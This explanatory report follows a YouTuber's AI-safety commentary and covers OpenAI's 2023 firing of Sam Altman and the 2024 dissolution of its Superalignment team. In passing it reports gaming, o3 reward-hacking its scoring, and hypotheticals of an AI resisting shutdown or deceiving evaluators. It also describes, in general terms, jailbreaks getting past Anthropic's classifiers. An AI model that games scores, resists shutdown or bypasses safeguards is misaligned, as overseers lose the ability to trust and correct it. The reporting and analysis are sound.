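# Dr Waku's coverage of OpenAI's governance crisis and safety-team departures

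## Dr Waku's channel and OpenAI's structure in 2023

Dr Waku is a YouTuber with a doctorate in computer science who explains artificial intelligence and its risks to a general audience. Two events at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, bear on how far anyone can trust an AI company to put safety ahead of growth. In November 2023 the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. OpenAI had formed the team in July 2023 to work out how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work), that is, how to make it pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

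Searches found no titles, dates or transcripts for Dr Waku's videos on these two events. The views this report attributes to Dr Waku come from short written posts that discuss neither event.

### The channel

Dr Waku (2025) uses the description "YouTuber, AI research scientist, computer science PhD" on the social network Bluesky. The YouTube channel opened in April 2023. By November 2024 it had 24,000 subscribers, and Dr Waku was using Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, to raise money for the next year's videos. On its second anniversary, 5 April 2025, the channel had 28,600 subscribers and 1.25 million views, which is small by YouTube's standards.

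Security tends to come up when other people interview Dr Waku. The ControlAI Podcast's *Intro to AI Security with Dr Waku* discusses how the training of language models leaves them open to manipulation, and the well-funded bad actors who already have access to current models. Mindblowers' *Will AI bring us a world of abundance or Cyberpunk?* is broader and discusses a coming "automation cliff" in the late 2020s and early 2030s, and people who may prefer virtual worlds and AI companions to physical ones.

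Dr Waku has posted less about companies and governments than about models. Dr Waku's clearest statement on regulation was a November 2024 post recommending a paper on why it makes sense for AI safety to focus on restricting compute (the computing power used to train, run and study AI models) rather than, say, talent. The usual reasoning is that a government can count chips and data centres and stop chip shipments, but can do very little about what researchers know. In March 2025 Dr Waku shared a story about an institution that had asked people not to bring devices with the Chinese model DeepSeek installed to a meeting, and remarked that a technological separation was growing alongside the ideological one. These posts do not amount to a theory of how AI companies behave.

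### Where the malicious goals come from

Dr Waku's most useful general idea is a way to separate the several confusing meanings of "AI safety". In March 2025, Dr Waku suggested asking where the malicious goals come from. Robustness problems involve no malicious goals, while in misuse they come from a human and in existential risk they come from the AI.

An AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, shows a robustness problem when it simply fails at a task. In June 2025 Dr Waku described a finding that agents' success rates have a half-life, as radioactive atoms do, meaning that the chance of failure is the same in each period of time. If the half-life is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). An agent that finishes half of its one-hour tasks would finish a quarter of its two-hour tasks and about 6% of its four-hour ones. Such failures could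 do a lot of damage in a hospital or a bank even if no person or AI intended harm.

The obvious example of misuse is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its own rules. Dr Waku thinks it is probably impossible to defend a language model completely against jailbreaks. The developer's rules and the user's request reach the model as text in the same prompt, and nothing in the machinery can make one take precedence over the other. Dr Waku gave the example of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which reported that 3,000 hours of attempts had failed to break a new defence called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic then opened a public contest, and within three weeks someone had built a universal jailbreak.

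Existential risk is the danger from an AI system whose goals put it in conflict with people. Such a system might, for instance, resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing something nobody meant it to do. In May 2025 Dr Waku pointed followers to a forthcoming book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known figures in AI safety.

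The scheme is neat, but at least one case from Dr Waku's own posts is hard to classify. In April 2025 Dr Waku relayed a report from METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's o3 model had tried, sometimes successfully, to "reward hack", which means to get a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. No human had asked for that. The model was hardly malicious in the ordinary sense, but it was pursuing something its designers did not want, which is a small example of the alignment problem. The case falls under robustness if "malicious" is taken strictly, but if the word covers any goal that works against people's intentions, the case is a minor and harmless example of the existential kind.

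OpenAI's own list of dangers avoids the difficulty by attributing malice only to humans, not to machines. *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), the announcement of the company's commercial arm, lists machines that pursue goals their operator misspecified, malicious humans who subvert deployed systems, and an out-of-control economy that grows without improving human lives. Dr Waku's scheme does not include the runaway economy or the conduct of the company that builds the AI, although the company's managers decide how much money, staff time and compute each of Dr Waku's problems gets. OpenAI's founders had tried to keep investors from controlling that decision.

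### A charity with a company beneath it

Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and several partners started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory (Fortune, 2023). In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said the founders had thought a public charity was the best way to pursue their mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A public charity has no shareholders. OpenAI's articles of incorporation contrast its mission with "the private gain of any person", a phrase that critics of a later restructuring quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

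OpenAI added in its 2018 Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, and the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously.

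OpenAI's leaders found that they needed far more compute than donations would buy. In *OpenAI LP*, they wrote that they expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and that no existing legal form let them raise that much while still serving the mission. So they created a new one, which they called a capped-profit company. It was a commercial arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money and give employees something like startup shares, but it limited how much investors and employees could earn.

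Under the cap, each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. For first-round investors the maximum was 100 times the money they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. The first-round cap would take effect only if the company succeeded on a scale that almost no company ever has, and below it, those investors wanted much the same things as investors in any startup. The cap governed who would own the proceeds of AGI, but it did very little to limit commercial pressure in the years before AGI.

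The nonprofit was supposed to restrain the company by controlling it. OpenAI first organised the company as a limited partnership, in which a general partner manages the business and limited partners contribute money or work for a share of the proceeds. The nonprofit was the general partner, with investors and employees as limited partners. All the limited partners signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. This warning appeared in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork. OpenAI added more legal entities in later years, but the nonprofit still controlled the capped-profit company, in which Microsoft held a minority economic interest. This chain of command was still in place in September 2025, when TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* described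 it.

### The six directors and their powers

Much therefore depended on the nonprofit board, which had six members in early November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. The other three did not work there: Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. The board had shrunk from eight members in March 2019, when five came from outside the company. Three of those five (Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis) had since left, and only Toner had joined.

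*Non-profit motives*, a press article of that month, reported that the bylaws let a majority of directors add or remove board members and hire or dismiss the chief executive. With six directors, a majority was four, so the insiders and the outsiders each needed one vote from the other group to do any of this. The outsiders had held a majority on the earlier eight-member board.

OpenAI nonetheless described the board as mostly independent, which was true by its own test of financial interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at once, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Altman held no shares directly, so he did not count toward the limit. The test addressed directors' financial motives, but not a director's desire to build the technology quickly or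 reluctance to vote against a colleague of eight years.

Investors had no vote on any of this. One expert told Fortune it was unusual for a venture that needs so much capital to give its investors no voice or control. *Non-profit motives* goes further and describes the board as answerable only to itself. That is nearly right, because the directors owed their duty to humanity, which cannot vote them out. State attorneys general do supervise charities under American law, which is why *Not For Private Gain*, a letter from critics, is addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But attorneys general intervene slowly and rarely, and are unlikely to have a view on who should run an AI laboratory.

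The board had an unusual power over Microsoft. OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, left the directors to determine when the company had attained AGI, which Microsoft's licences did not cover. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that, under that deal, a declaration by OpenAI that it had developed AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to the technology. On paper, then, a handful of directors with no shares could cut off the company's largest backer by deciding that OpenAI had attained AGI. It is uncertain how free they were to do so. The definition is vague enough to argue over for years, and TechRepublic notes that the two companies may have settled, for the purposes of their contract, on a product that generates $100 billion in profits. If so, the decision would have depended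 as much on accounting as on the board's judgment.

### Money, machines and staff

Microsoft had pledged $1 billion and its Azure cloud services to OpenAI around the time of the 2019 change, and it invested far more later. In return, it could earn a capped profit and, more valuable in the short run, build OpenAI's models into its own products. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres. A board that fell out with Microsoft would have had to find billions of dollars' worth of compute elsewhere, from suppliers who knew about the dispute. Microsoft also stood to lose a good deal, since its plans by then depended on a company it could not direct.

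The nonprofit's own finances gave it no such leverage. It fully controlled the business but held only roughly 2% of the equity, according to 2023 reporting that *Not For Private Gain* cites. It also had the right to all profits above the caps, which might one day be worth an enormous sum but provided no money in the meantime. In October 2025 the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The profit caps were removed, and OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the nonprofit's stake as 26% and Microsoft's as roughly 27%.

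OpenAI had around 100 employees in March 2019, when it said it was concentrating exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. By November 2023 it had about 700 employees and one of the most successful commercial products in the world, ChatGPT. Many employees held equity, and a share sale valuing the company at $86 billion was due to close within weeks. A researcher who had joined early could make more from their shares than from a career's salary. That money depended on buyers' continued confidence in the company, which depended on who ran it and who worked there.

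OpenAI's legal design depended partly on what people in the field call safety culture, meaning how far an organisation's habits, priorities and rewards favour safety when it conflicts with other aims. Every employee had signed a paper that put the Charter above their own stake, but their pay rose with the value of the company. These did not conflict as long as serving the mission and growing the business called for the same decisions. Until the autumn of 2023, nobody had tested what the staff would do if the board said that they called for different ones. The directors could replace the chief executive with four votes, but they could not make several hundred engineers stay when Microsoft or any of OpenAI's competitors would have been glad to hire them.

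## How the board fired Sam Altman and why Altman returned

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. According to OpenAI's announcement (2023), the directors had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this kept them from doing their job, but they gave no examples. The three outside directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, needed one insider's vote for a majority, and Sutskever provided it.

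### A year of preparation and ten minutes' notice

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist as well as a director. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) summarizes his May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. His dossier on Altman ran to 52 pages. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of earlier questioning in the case, adds that one or more of the outside directors had asked him for screenshots to support his claims. On the dossier's first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other.

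Altman heard the news on a video call, with five to ten minutes' warning. Microsoft's executives got about one minute, and the other investors got none. The directors probably kept the decision secret because they had only the four votes they needed, and Altman could have pressed Sutskever to change his vote if he had known. But the secrecy also meant that they had not arranged for anyone to defend the decision once it was public. They made Murati interim chief executive and praised her at length, but she spent her two days in the job trying to bring Altman back.

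### Five days in November

The directors wanted Brockman to stay on as president, but he quit within hours. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also quit. O'Brien (2023) reported the next day, in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, that Brockman said he and Altman were "shocked and saddened by what the board did". By firing Altman, the directors had used the only real power they held over him. They could still hurt OpenAI, but they could do little further harm to Altman because he was already out and investors were offering to back a new venture.

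Investors had no vote, but they could withhold money. The firing put in doubt a pending share sale, led by Thrive Capital, that employees expected to pay them. Several investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. Thrive and Microsoft pressed for Altman's return. On Saturday the directors agreed in principle to resign and reinstate him, but the two sides missed the deadline for a deal.

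On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati and two other executives were by then pushing for a new board, but the directors looked for a different chief executive instead. Two candidates reportedly turned them down, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, refused to discuss a merger. They settled on Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who was the second chief executive they had appointed in three days. Shear then threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary of the leadership changes.

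It is unclear why the directors explained so little when they had 52 pages to draw on. They may have feared a defamation suit or wanted to protect the employees who had talked to them. Either would be a respectable reason, but they lost the argument by staying silent. Nadella was still complaining about their silence at the 2026 trial. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he testified he "never got clarity" about the supposed lack of candour and called the firing "amateur city".

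Microsoft responded to Shear's appointment by hiring Altman and Brockman for a new AI research group and offering OpenAI's staff jobs at matching pay. An OpenAI engineer who quit on Friday would have given up a salary and perhaps a fortune in unsold shares. By Monday the salary was safe, but the shares looked likely to lose most of their value unless Altman came back, so threatening to leave had become the best way to protect them.

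On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, about 97%, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. The letter does not show whether they acted out of devotion to Altman or greed, though people have read it as proof of each. Loyalty, money, anger at an unexplained decision and fear would all have been reasons to sign. Toner later said that many employees had worried about retaliation if they did not support Altman. The employees never had to carry out their threat, so nobody found out how many would have moved to Microsoft, or how well Microsoft could have absorbed them.

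The directors could have refused the letter's demands. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised, but with Altman and Brockman gone the board had four members, and the three outsiders were still a majority. They owed their duty to humanity and had no obligation to protect anyone's shares. But if the staff had left, the same researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, which already owned the data centres, with no charity above them and no Charter. Within three days, nearly the whole workforce of a leading AI company was ready to change employers, which illustrates the case Dr Waku later endorsed for restricting compute instead of talent.

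Sutskever's reversal fits this account. Fortune (2026) reports that he testified he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He was judging what the firing would do to OpenAI rather than retracting what he had written about Altman, and he confirmed at the trial that he had written it.

### The terms of the return

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. He had demanded that all four directors who voted against him resign. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever did, but D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director.

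The departing directors did win some concessions. Altman and Brockman gave up their own board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation of his conduct. Altman and Taylor told staff on 29 November that Microsoft had gained a non-voting board observer. In the same message, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer, though it came close to losing some customers, as more than a hundred had contacted Anthropic during the crisis. The share sale went ahead.

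### What the directors thought Altman had done

There was no official explanation for the firing, so the press offered several. The most dramatic was that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning, code-named Q*, that might endanger humanity. Columbia Journalism Review noted that a number of sources soon "poured cold water" on the idea that Q* was such a breakthrough or had led to the firing. Other reports focused on a quarrel between Altman and Toner, whom many people associated with effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of AI catastrophe seriously. Because of that association, the board's opponents could present the firing as the work of people frightened by science fiction.

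Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, in a podcast interview that Hetzner (2024) covered for Fortune. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. According to Toner, the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She said Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company but had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. He had also, she said, given the directors inaccurate information more than once about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Toner added that two executives had come to the board with screenshots and complaints of "psychological abuse".

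The board had reason to be annoyed that it learned about OpenAI's most important product from social media, but few boards would fire anyone over that. The complaint about the fund is more serious, because OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules depended on knowing which directors had money at stake.

The most specific example on safety comes from a 2025 book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from the book, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. Altman may have misremembered. But the directors had few other ways to learn what the committee had decided, and a false report would have left them thinking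 the checks had worked.

In October 2023 Toner published an academic paper that praised Anthropic's safety practices, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. In *OpenAI #12*, the AI commentator Zvi considers this the decisive charge, that Altman misrepresented to some directors what others had said in order to force out one he disliked. Toner's removal would have left five directors, with the three insiders able to outvote the other two, which supports Zvi's view. If the charge is true, Altman was trying to change the body that supervised him by deceiving its members, and it is difficult to think of a better reason for a board to dismiss a chief executive.

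The directors had also worried about an older arrangement, in which Altman had told two colleagues, one of them Brockman, that he would step down if both ever asked him to. Brockman called the pact informal and "purely altruistic". It looked to the directors as if Altman had appointed a "shadow board", in the words of a report that Zvi discusses in *OpenAI #16*.

### The law firm's review

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation that Altman had accepted, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately given the directors' reasons, and that a breakdown of trust between them and Altman led to the firing. It also found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. It criticised them for acting without a full inquiry, without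 notifying the people most affected and without giving Altman a chance to reply.

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board took this as a vindication, declared its full confidence in him and returned him to the board. The vindication is rather weak, because boards hardly ever have to fire a chief executive, and the directors had never said they had to. They had said that they no longer trusted him, which the review confirmed.

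WilmerHale's review found that the decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of worries about the pace of development, which counts against the view that safety was the cause. The finding warrants some caution because the committee that hired WilmerHale consisted of Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman, and because OpenAI released no full report that would let outsiders check the reasoning. The New Yorker also reported in April 2026 that the dossier by Sutskever and others accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety.

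Still, the finding and the dossier can both be right. WilmerHale ruled out one safety explanation for the firing, that the directors thought some product was dangerous or that OpenAI was moving too fast. Toner's complaint was that the directors could not tell how well the safety processes were working, because Altman's reports about them were unreliable. That could alarm a board even if it had no view about any particular model.

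The honesty explanation is the stronger of the two because it covers more of the evidence. The startup fund, the complaints from executives and the attempt to remove Toner were not disputes about how dangerous AI is, and the directors did not ask anyone to slow down or stop a model in their announcement. They thought Altman had misled them about safety, among other subjects. Safety was probably the subject that mattered most to their mission, but they might well have fired him over the others alone.

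### The same witnesses under oath

Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by restructuring. Musk, who by then owned a competing AI company, also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, so his lawyers had good reason to ask about Altman's honesty.

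Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Murati said in video testimony that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth. Her evidence is more credible than another director's would be because she had worked to bring him back, although she was hardly neutral after her many talks with Sutskever. Sutskever had no obvious reason to embarrass OpenAI's chief executive, since he had a financial stake in the company.

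When Altman took the stand, Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reports. Three of the four had voted to fire him, so the testimony mostly repeats the original accusation. The oath adds some weight, since they risked a perjury charge if they made it up.

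On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, Fortune (2026) reports, and Altman kept his job. The trial did not settle who was right, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* describes the allegations of manipulation and a toxic work culture as "largely unresolved by the verdict".

### Who could fire Altman now

The verdict also left OpenAI's new structure in place. Since the October 2025 conversion, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, have each had their own board. OpenAI says the Foundation governs the company. Fortune (2025) slightly more cautiously describes the company as "technically under the control" of the nonprofit.

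The board of an American corporation ordinarily appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so OpenAI Group's board should now have the direct power to fire Altman. The Foundation would act through its control of that board. Foundation directors who wanted to repeat the 2023 vote might first have to replace some of the Group's directors, which would take longer and be harder to keep secret.

Some of the changes since 2023 would help with the problem Toner described. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. It also formed a safety committee, which Altman left in 2024. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and may attend all meetings of the company's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions. The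 Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee. He too may observe the company's board without voting, the same status Microsoft obtained in 2023.

Better information may help directors spot a misleading report sooner, but it would not protect them from a repeat of what happened after the vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale, and described the company as on track for one of the largest stock market listings in history. OpenAI was still private in late 2026, with about 4,500 employees. Staff and investors other than Microsoft and the Foundation owned roughly 54% of it, and the Foundation's share had fallen from 26% to 22.5%. Far more money would now be at risk if a board fired Altman and the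 staff revolted again, and after a listing, shareholders could react within minutes by trading their shares.

Even without a change in the law, a future board could avoid some of the earlier board's mistakes by investigating before it votes, publishing its reasons and finding a successor willing to defend them. Finding a successor might not be the hardest part, since Altman wrote in his November 2023 message that OpenAI's leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". The directors had not consulted that team before they acted, and much of it then helped to bring him back.

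## How the Superalignment team lost its leaders and was dissolved

Sutskever lost his board seat in November 2023, but he was nominally still OpenAI's chief scientist and co-leader, with Leike, of the Superalignment team. The team worked on what Dr Waku calls existential risk. It relied on the company's managers for compute, and Sutskever had just voted to fire the chief executive.

### An AI that does alignment research

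When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Developers usually made a language model behave by having people rate its answers, then training it to produce more of what they rated highly. That works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model wrote a million lines of code with a subtle flaw, most raters would miss it, and the training would reward code that merely looked right.

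OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and run it on a vast amount of compute. The team would use AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. It would check the resulting model by automatically searching for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internals. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

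Leike defended the plan in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He said he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and doubted that anyone did. But he thought researchers only had to align the next generation of models, which could then help align the generation after that. He argued that evaluating research is easier than producing it, so people could use an AI to suggest ideas they would not have thought of, and then check those ideas themselves.

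In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi welcomed the "serious firepower" but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier. For example, a researcher AI with its own goals might propose a method that passes every test people know how to run. Anyone relying on its work would have to trust it before knowing how to make an AI trustworthy.

The team did test part of the idea. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Collin Burns and colleagues used a weak model as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. They had this teacher, a model about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, answer a set of tasks, then trained the far stronger GPT-4 on its answers, mistakes included. They then measured how far this student had closed the gap between its teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher scored 60%, the GPT-4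 trained on correct answers scored 90% and the student scored 84%, the student would have recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80%.

GPT-4, the student, reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when trained with a technique that strengthened its confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what the team needed. The experiment also did not test a student that was trying to mislead its teacher.

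OpenAI kept working on AI that does research after it dissolved the Superalignment team, which had wanted an AI research scientist for alignment. In April 2025, almost a year later, Dr Waku described PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which a model has to understand an AI research paper, write the code and run the experiments from scratch. As Dr Waku put it, the AI must become a research scientist.

### What the 20% pledge promised

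OpenAI pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years, which excluded any compute it secured later. Suppose that by July 2023 it had secured 100 units of computing time, counting contracts for machines it had not yet received. The team's share would be 20 units, or five a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If new contracts then raised OpenAI's total to 1,000 units, the team would still get 20, not the 200 it would get from a pledge of 20% of all compute. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while using 98% of its compute for other things.

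Many people thought OpenAI had promised more than that. Wiblin told listeners that OpenAI was handing over "20% of their computational resources". He believed the project was the best-resourced attempt anywhere to align superintelligence, which may well have been true even on the narrower reading of the promise.

The wording also left the timing open, and team members told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn in May 2024 that OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%. There was a decent argument for holding most of the compute back, since the plan's heaviest use of it would be running the automated researcher, which did not exist yet.

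That argument does not explain why managers turned down small requests. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by TheBlaze, the team never received the promised compute, and one member said managers often refused requests for even a fraction of it. Kahn heard much the same from about half a dozen people. These sources were anonymous and some may have been aggrieved, but Leike soon said publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute". Chips were scarce in those years and every group at OpenAI probably wanted more, but a pledge of a fixed amount is only useful if it holds when other teams want the same chips.

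### The departures

The team was losing people before its leaders left. William Saunders resigned in February 2024. In April, OpenAI dismissed two other members, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Two safety-minded colleagues from outside the team, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, resigned around the same time. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. The Decoder, citing Vox, counted at least seven departures among AGI safety staff between November 2023 and mid-May 2024, and described a loss of trust in Altman.

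Aschenbrenner disputes the reason for his dismissal. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He had also sent the board a memo calling the company's security inadequate. He said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure. If he is right, OpenAI fired him partly for giving directors information they needed.

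On 14 May, the day after OpenAI unveiled its GPT-4o model, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Leike posted "I resigned" almost immediately afterward (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI made Jakub Pachocki chief scientist, six months after he had quit in protest at Altman's firing. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* initially said the reasons were unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI".

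Leike gave his reasons on Friday 17 May. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time and had reached "a breaking point". He said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society. The same day, OpenAI confirmed to Wired that it had disbanded the team and that other research groups would absorb its work, Quartz reports.

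Sutskever sounded much happier in his farewell message, writing that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and ..." (Fortune, 2024). This is hard to reconcile with the 52 pages he had compiled on Altman's honesty, unless he had changed his mind, trusted the rest of the company to make up for its chief executive, or was just being polite. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and said this would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. He would have had little reason to set up a company on those terms if he had been fully satisfied with how OpenAI worked.

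Leike's account deserves more weight because he made specific complaints about a team he ran, at some risk to himself, and other people confirmed his complaint about compute. He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later, so he may have had an interest in making OpenAI look bad, but he could have moved to a competitor without saying anything.

### The exit contracts

OpenAI's exit contracts are one reason former employees had said so little. Employees earned much of their pay in a form of equity that vested over time, and they would normally keep vested shares after leaving. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI gave departing employees an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested shares.

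Former employees who signed still faced some pressure. OpenAI was private, so they could cash in their shares only at the occasional sales it organised, and its documents allowed it to exclude people from those sales. A former researcher with $2 million in shares on paper had good reason to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI for years.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Most people would not take that risk to complain online, so the silence or praise of employees who left earlier is very weak evidence that they were content. Sutskever and Leike both published their statements while the old terms were in force.

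Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he had not known about the provision, should have known, and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. He may have been telling the truth, since chief executives sign many documents they do not read closely. Even so, OpenAI's lawyers and personnel managers had used the threat on departing staff, and nobody had stopped them.

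Within a week OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clause, except where the company had promised not to criticise them in return, and told them it would not cancel their vested shares. OpenAI made these concessions only after a reporter had obtained the documents.

In June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns. They asked AI companies for an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators, and for a promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories accused the company of recklessness but gave few details. Confidentiality may explain the lack of detail,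 but outsiders still could not check most of the accusation.

### OpenAI's reply

Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024) reports that Altman agreed with Leike, writing that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. The next day Brockman posted a longer statement from himself and Altman, which did not explain what had happened to the compute. They said that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks of AGI and laid the foundations for releasing capable systems safely. They also said that nobody had a proven plan for the path to AGI, and that they would accept later release dates if models took longer to meet the company's safety standard.

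OpenAI said it dissolved the team to integrate its members more deeply into the rest of the company's research. This reasoning has some merit, because the engineers who train a model make hundreds of choices that affect its behaviour, and a separate safety team may hear about those choices too late to change them. Other staff may also come to think of safety as somebody else's job. Human rating of answers, which Leike had helped to develop, made a difference because it became part of how OpenAI trained its products.

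The argument is much stronger for the safety of current models than for the safety of superintelligence, which was the team's purpose. Researchers scattered among product groups have to meet those groups' deadlines, and a launch in six weeks will usually take priority over research that might pay off in 2027. They also have no leader whose job is to request compute for them, and outsiders can no longer tell how much they get.

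In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". In the invented example, that could mean 200 units instead of 20. But "safety efforts" can include blocking jailbreaks and filtering harmful answers, which a company with a popular chatbot has to do anyway, so OpenAI could meet the new pledge without devoting any computing resources to aligning superintelligence.

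### More departures and a training pause

Schulman lasted less than three months as Leike's successor. In August, Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, reducing the group from about 30 to about 16. Those who left included Schulman and seven lesser-known researchers, among them Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* had twelve authors, and at least seven of them left OpenAI within nine months of its publication.

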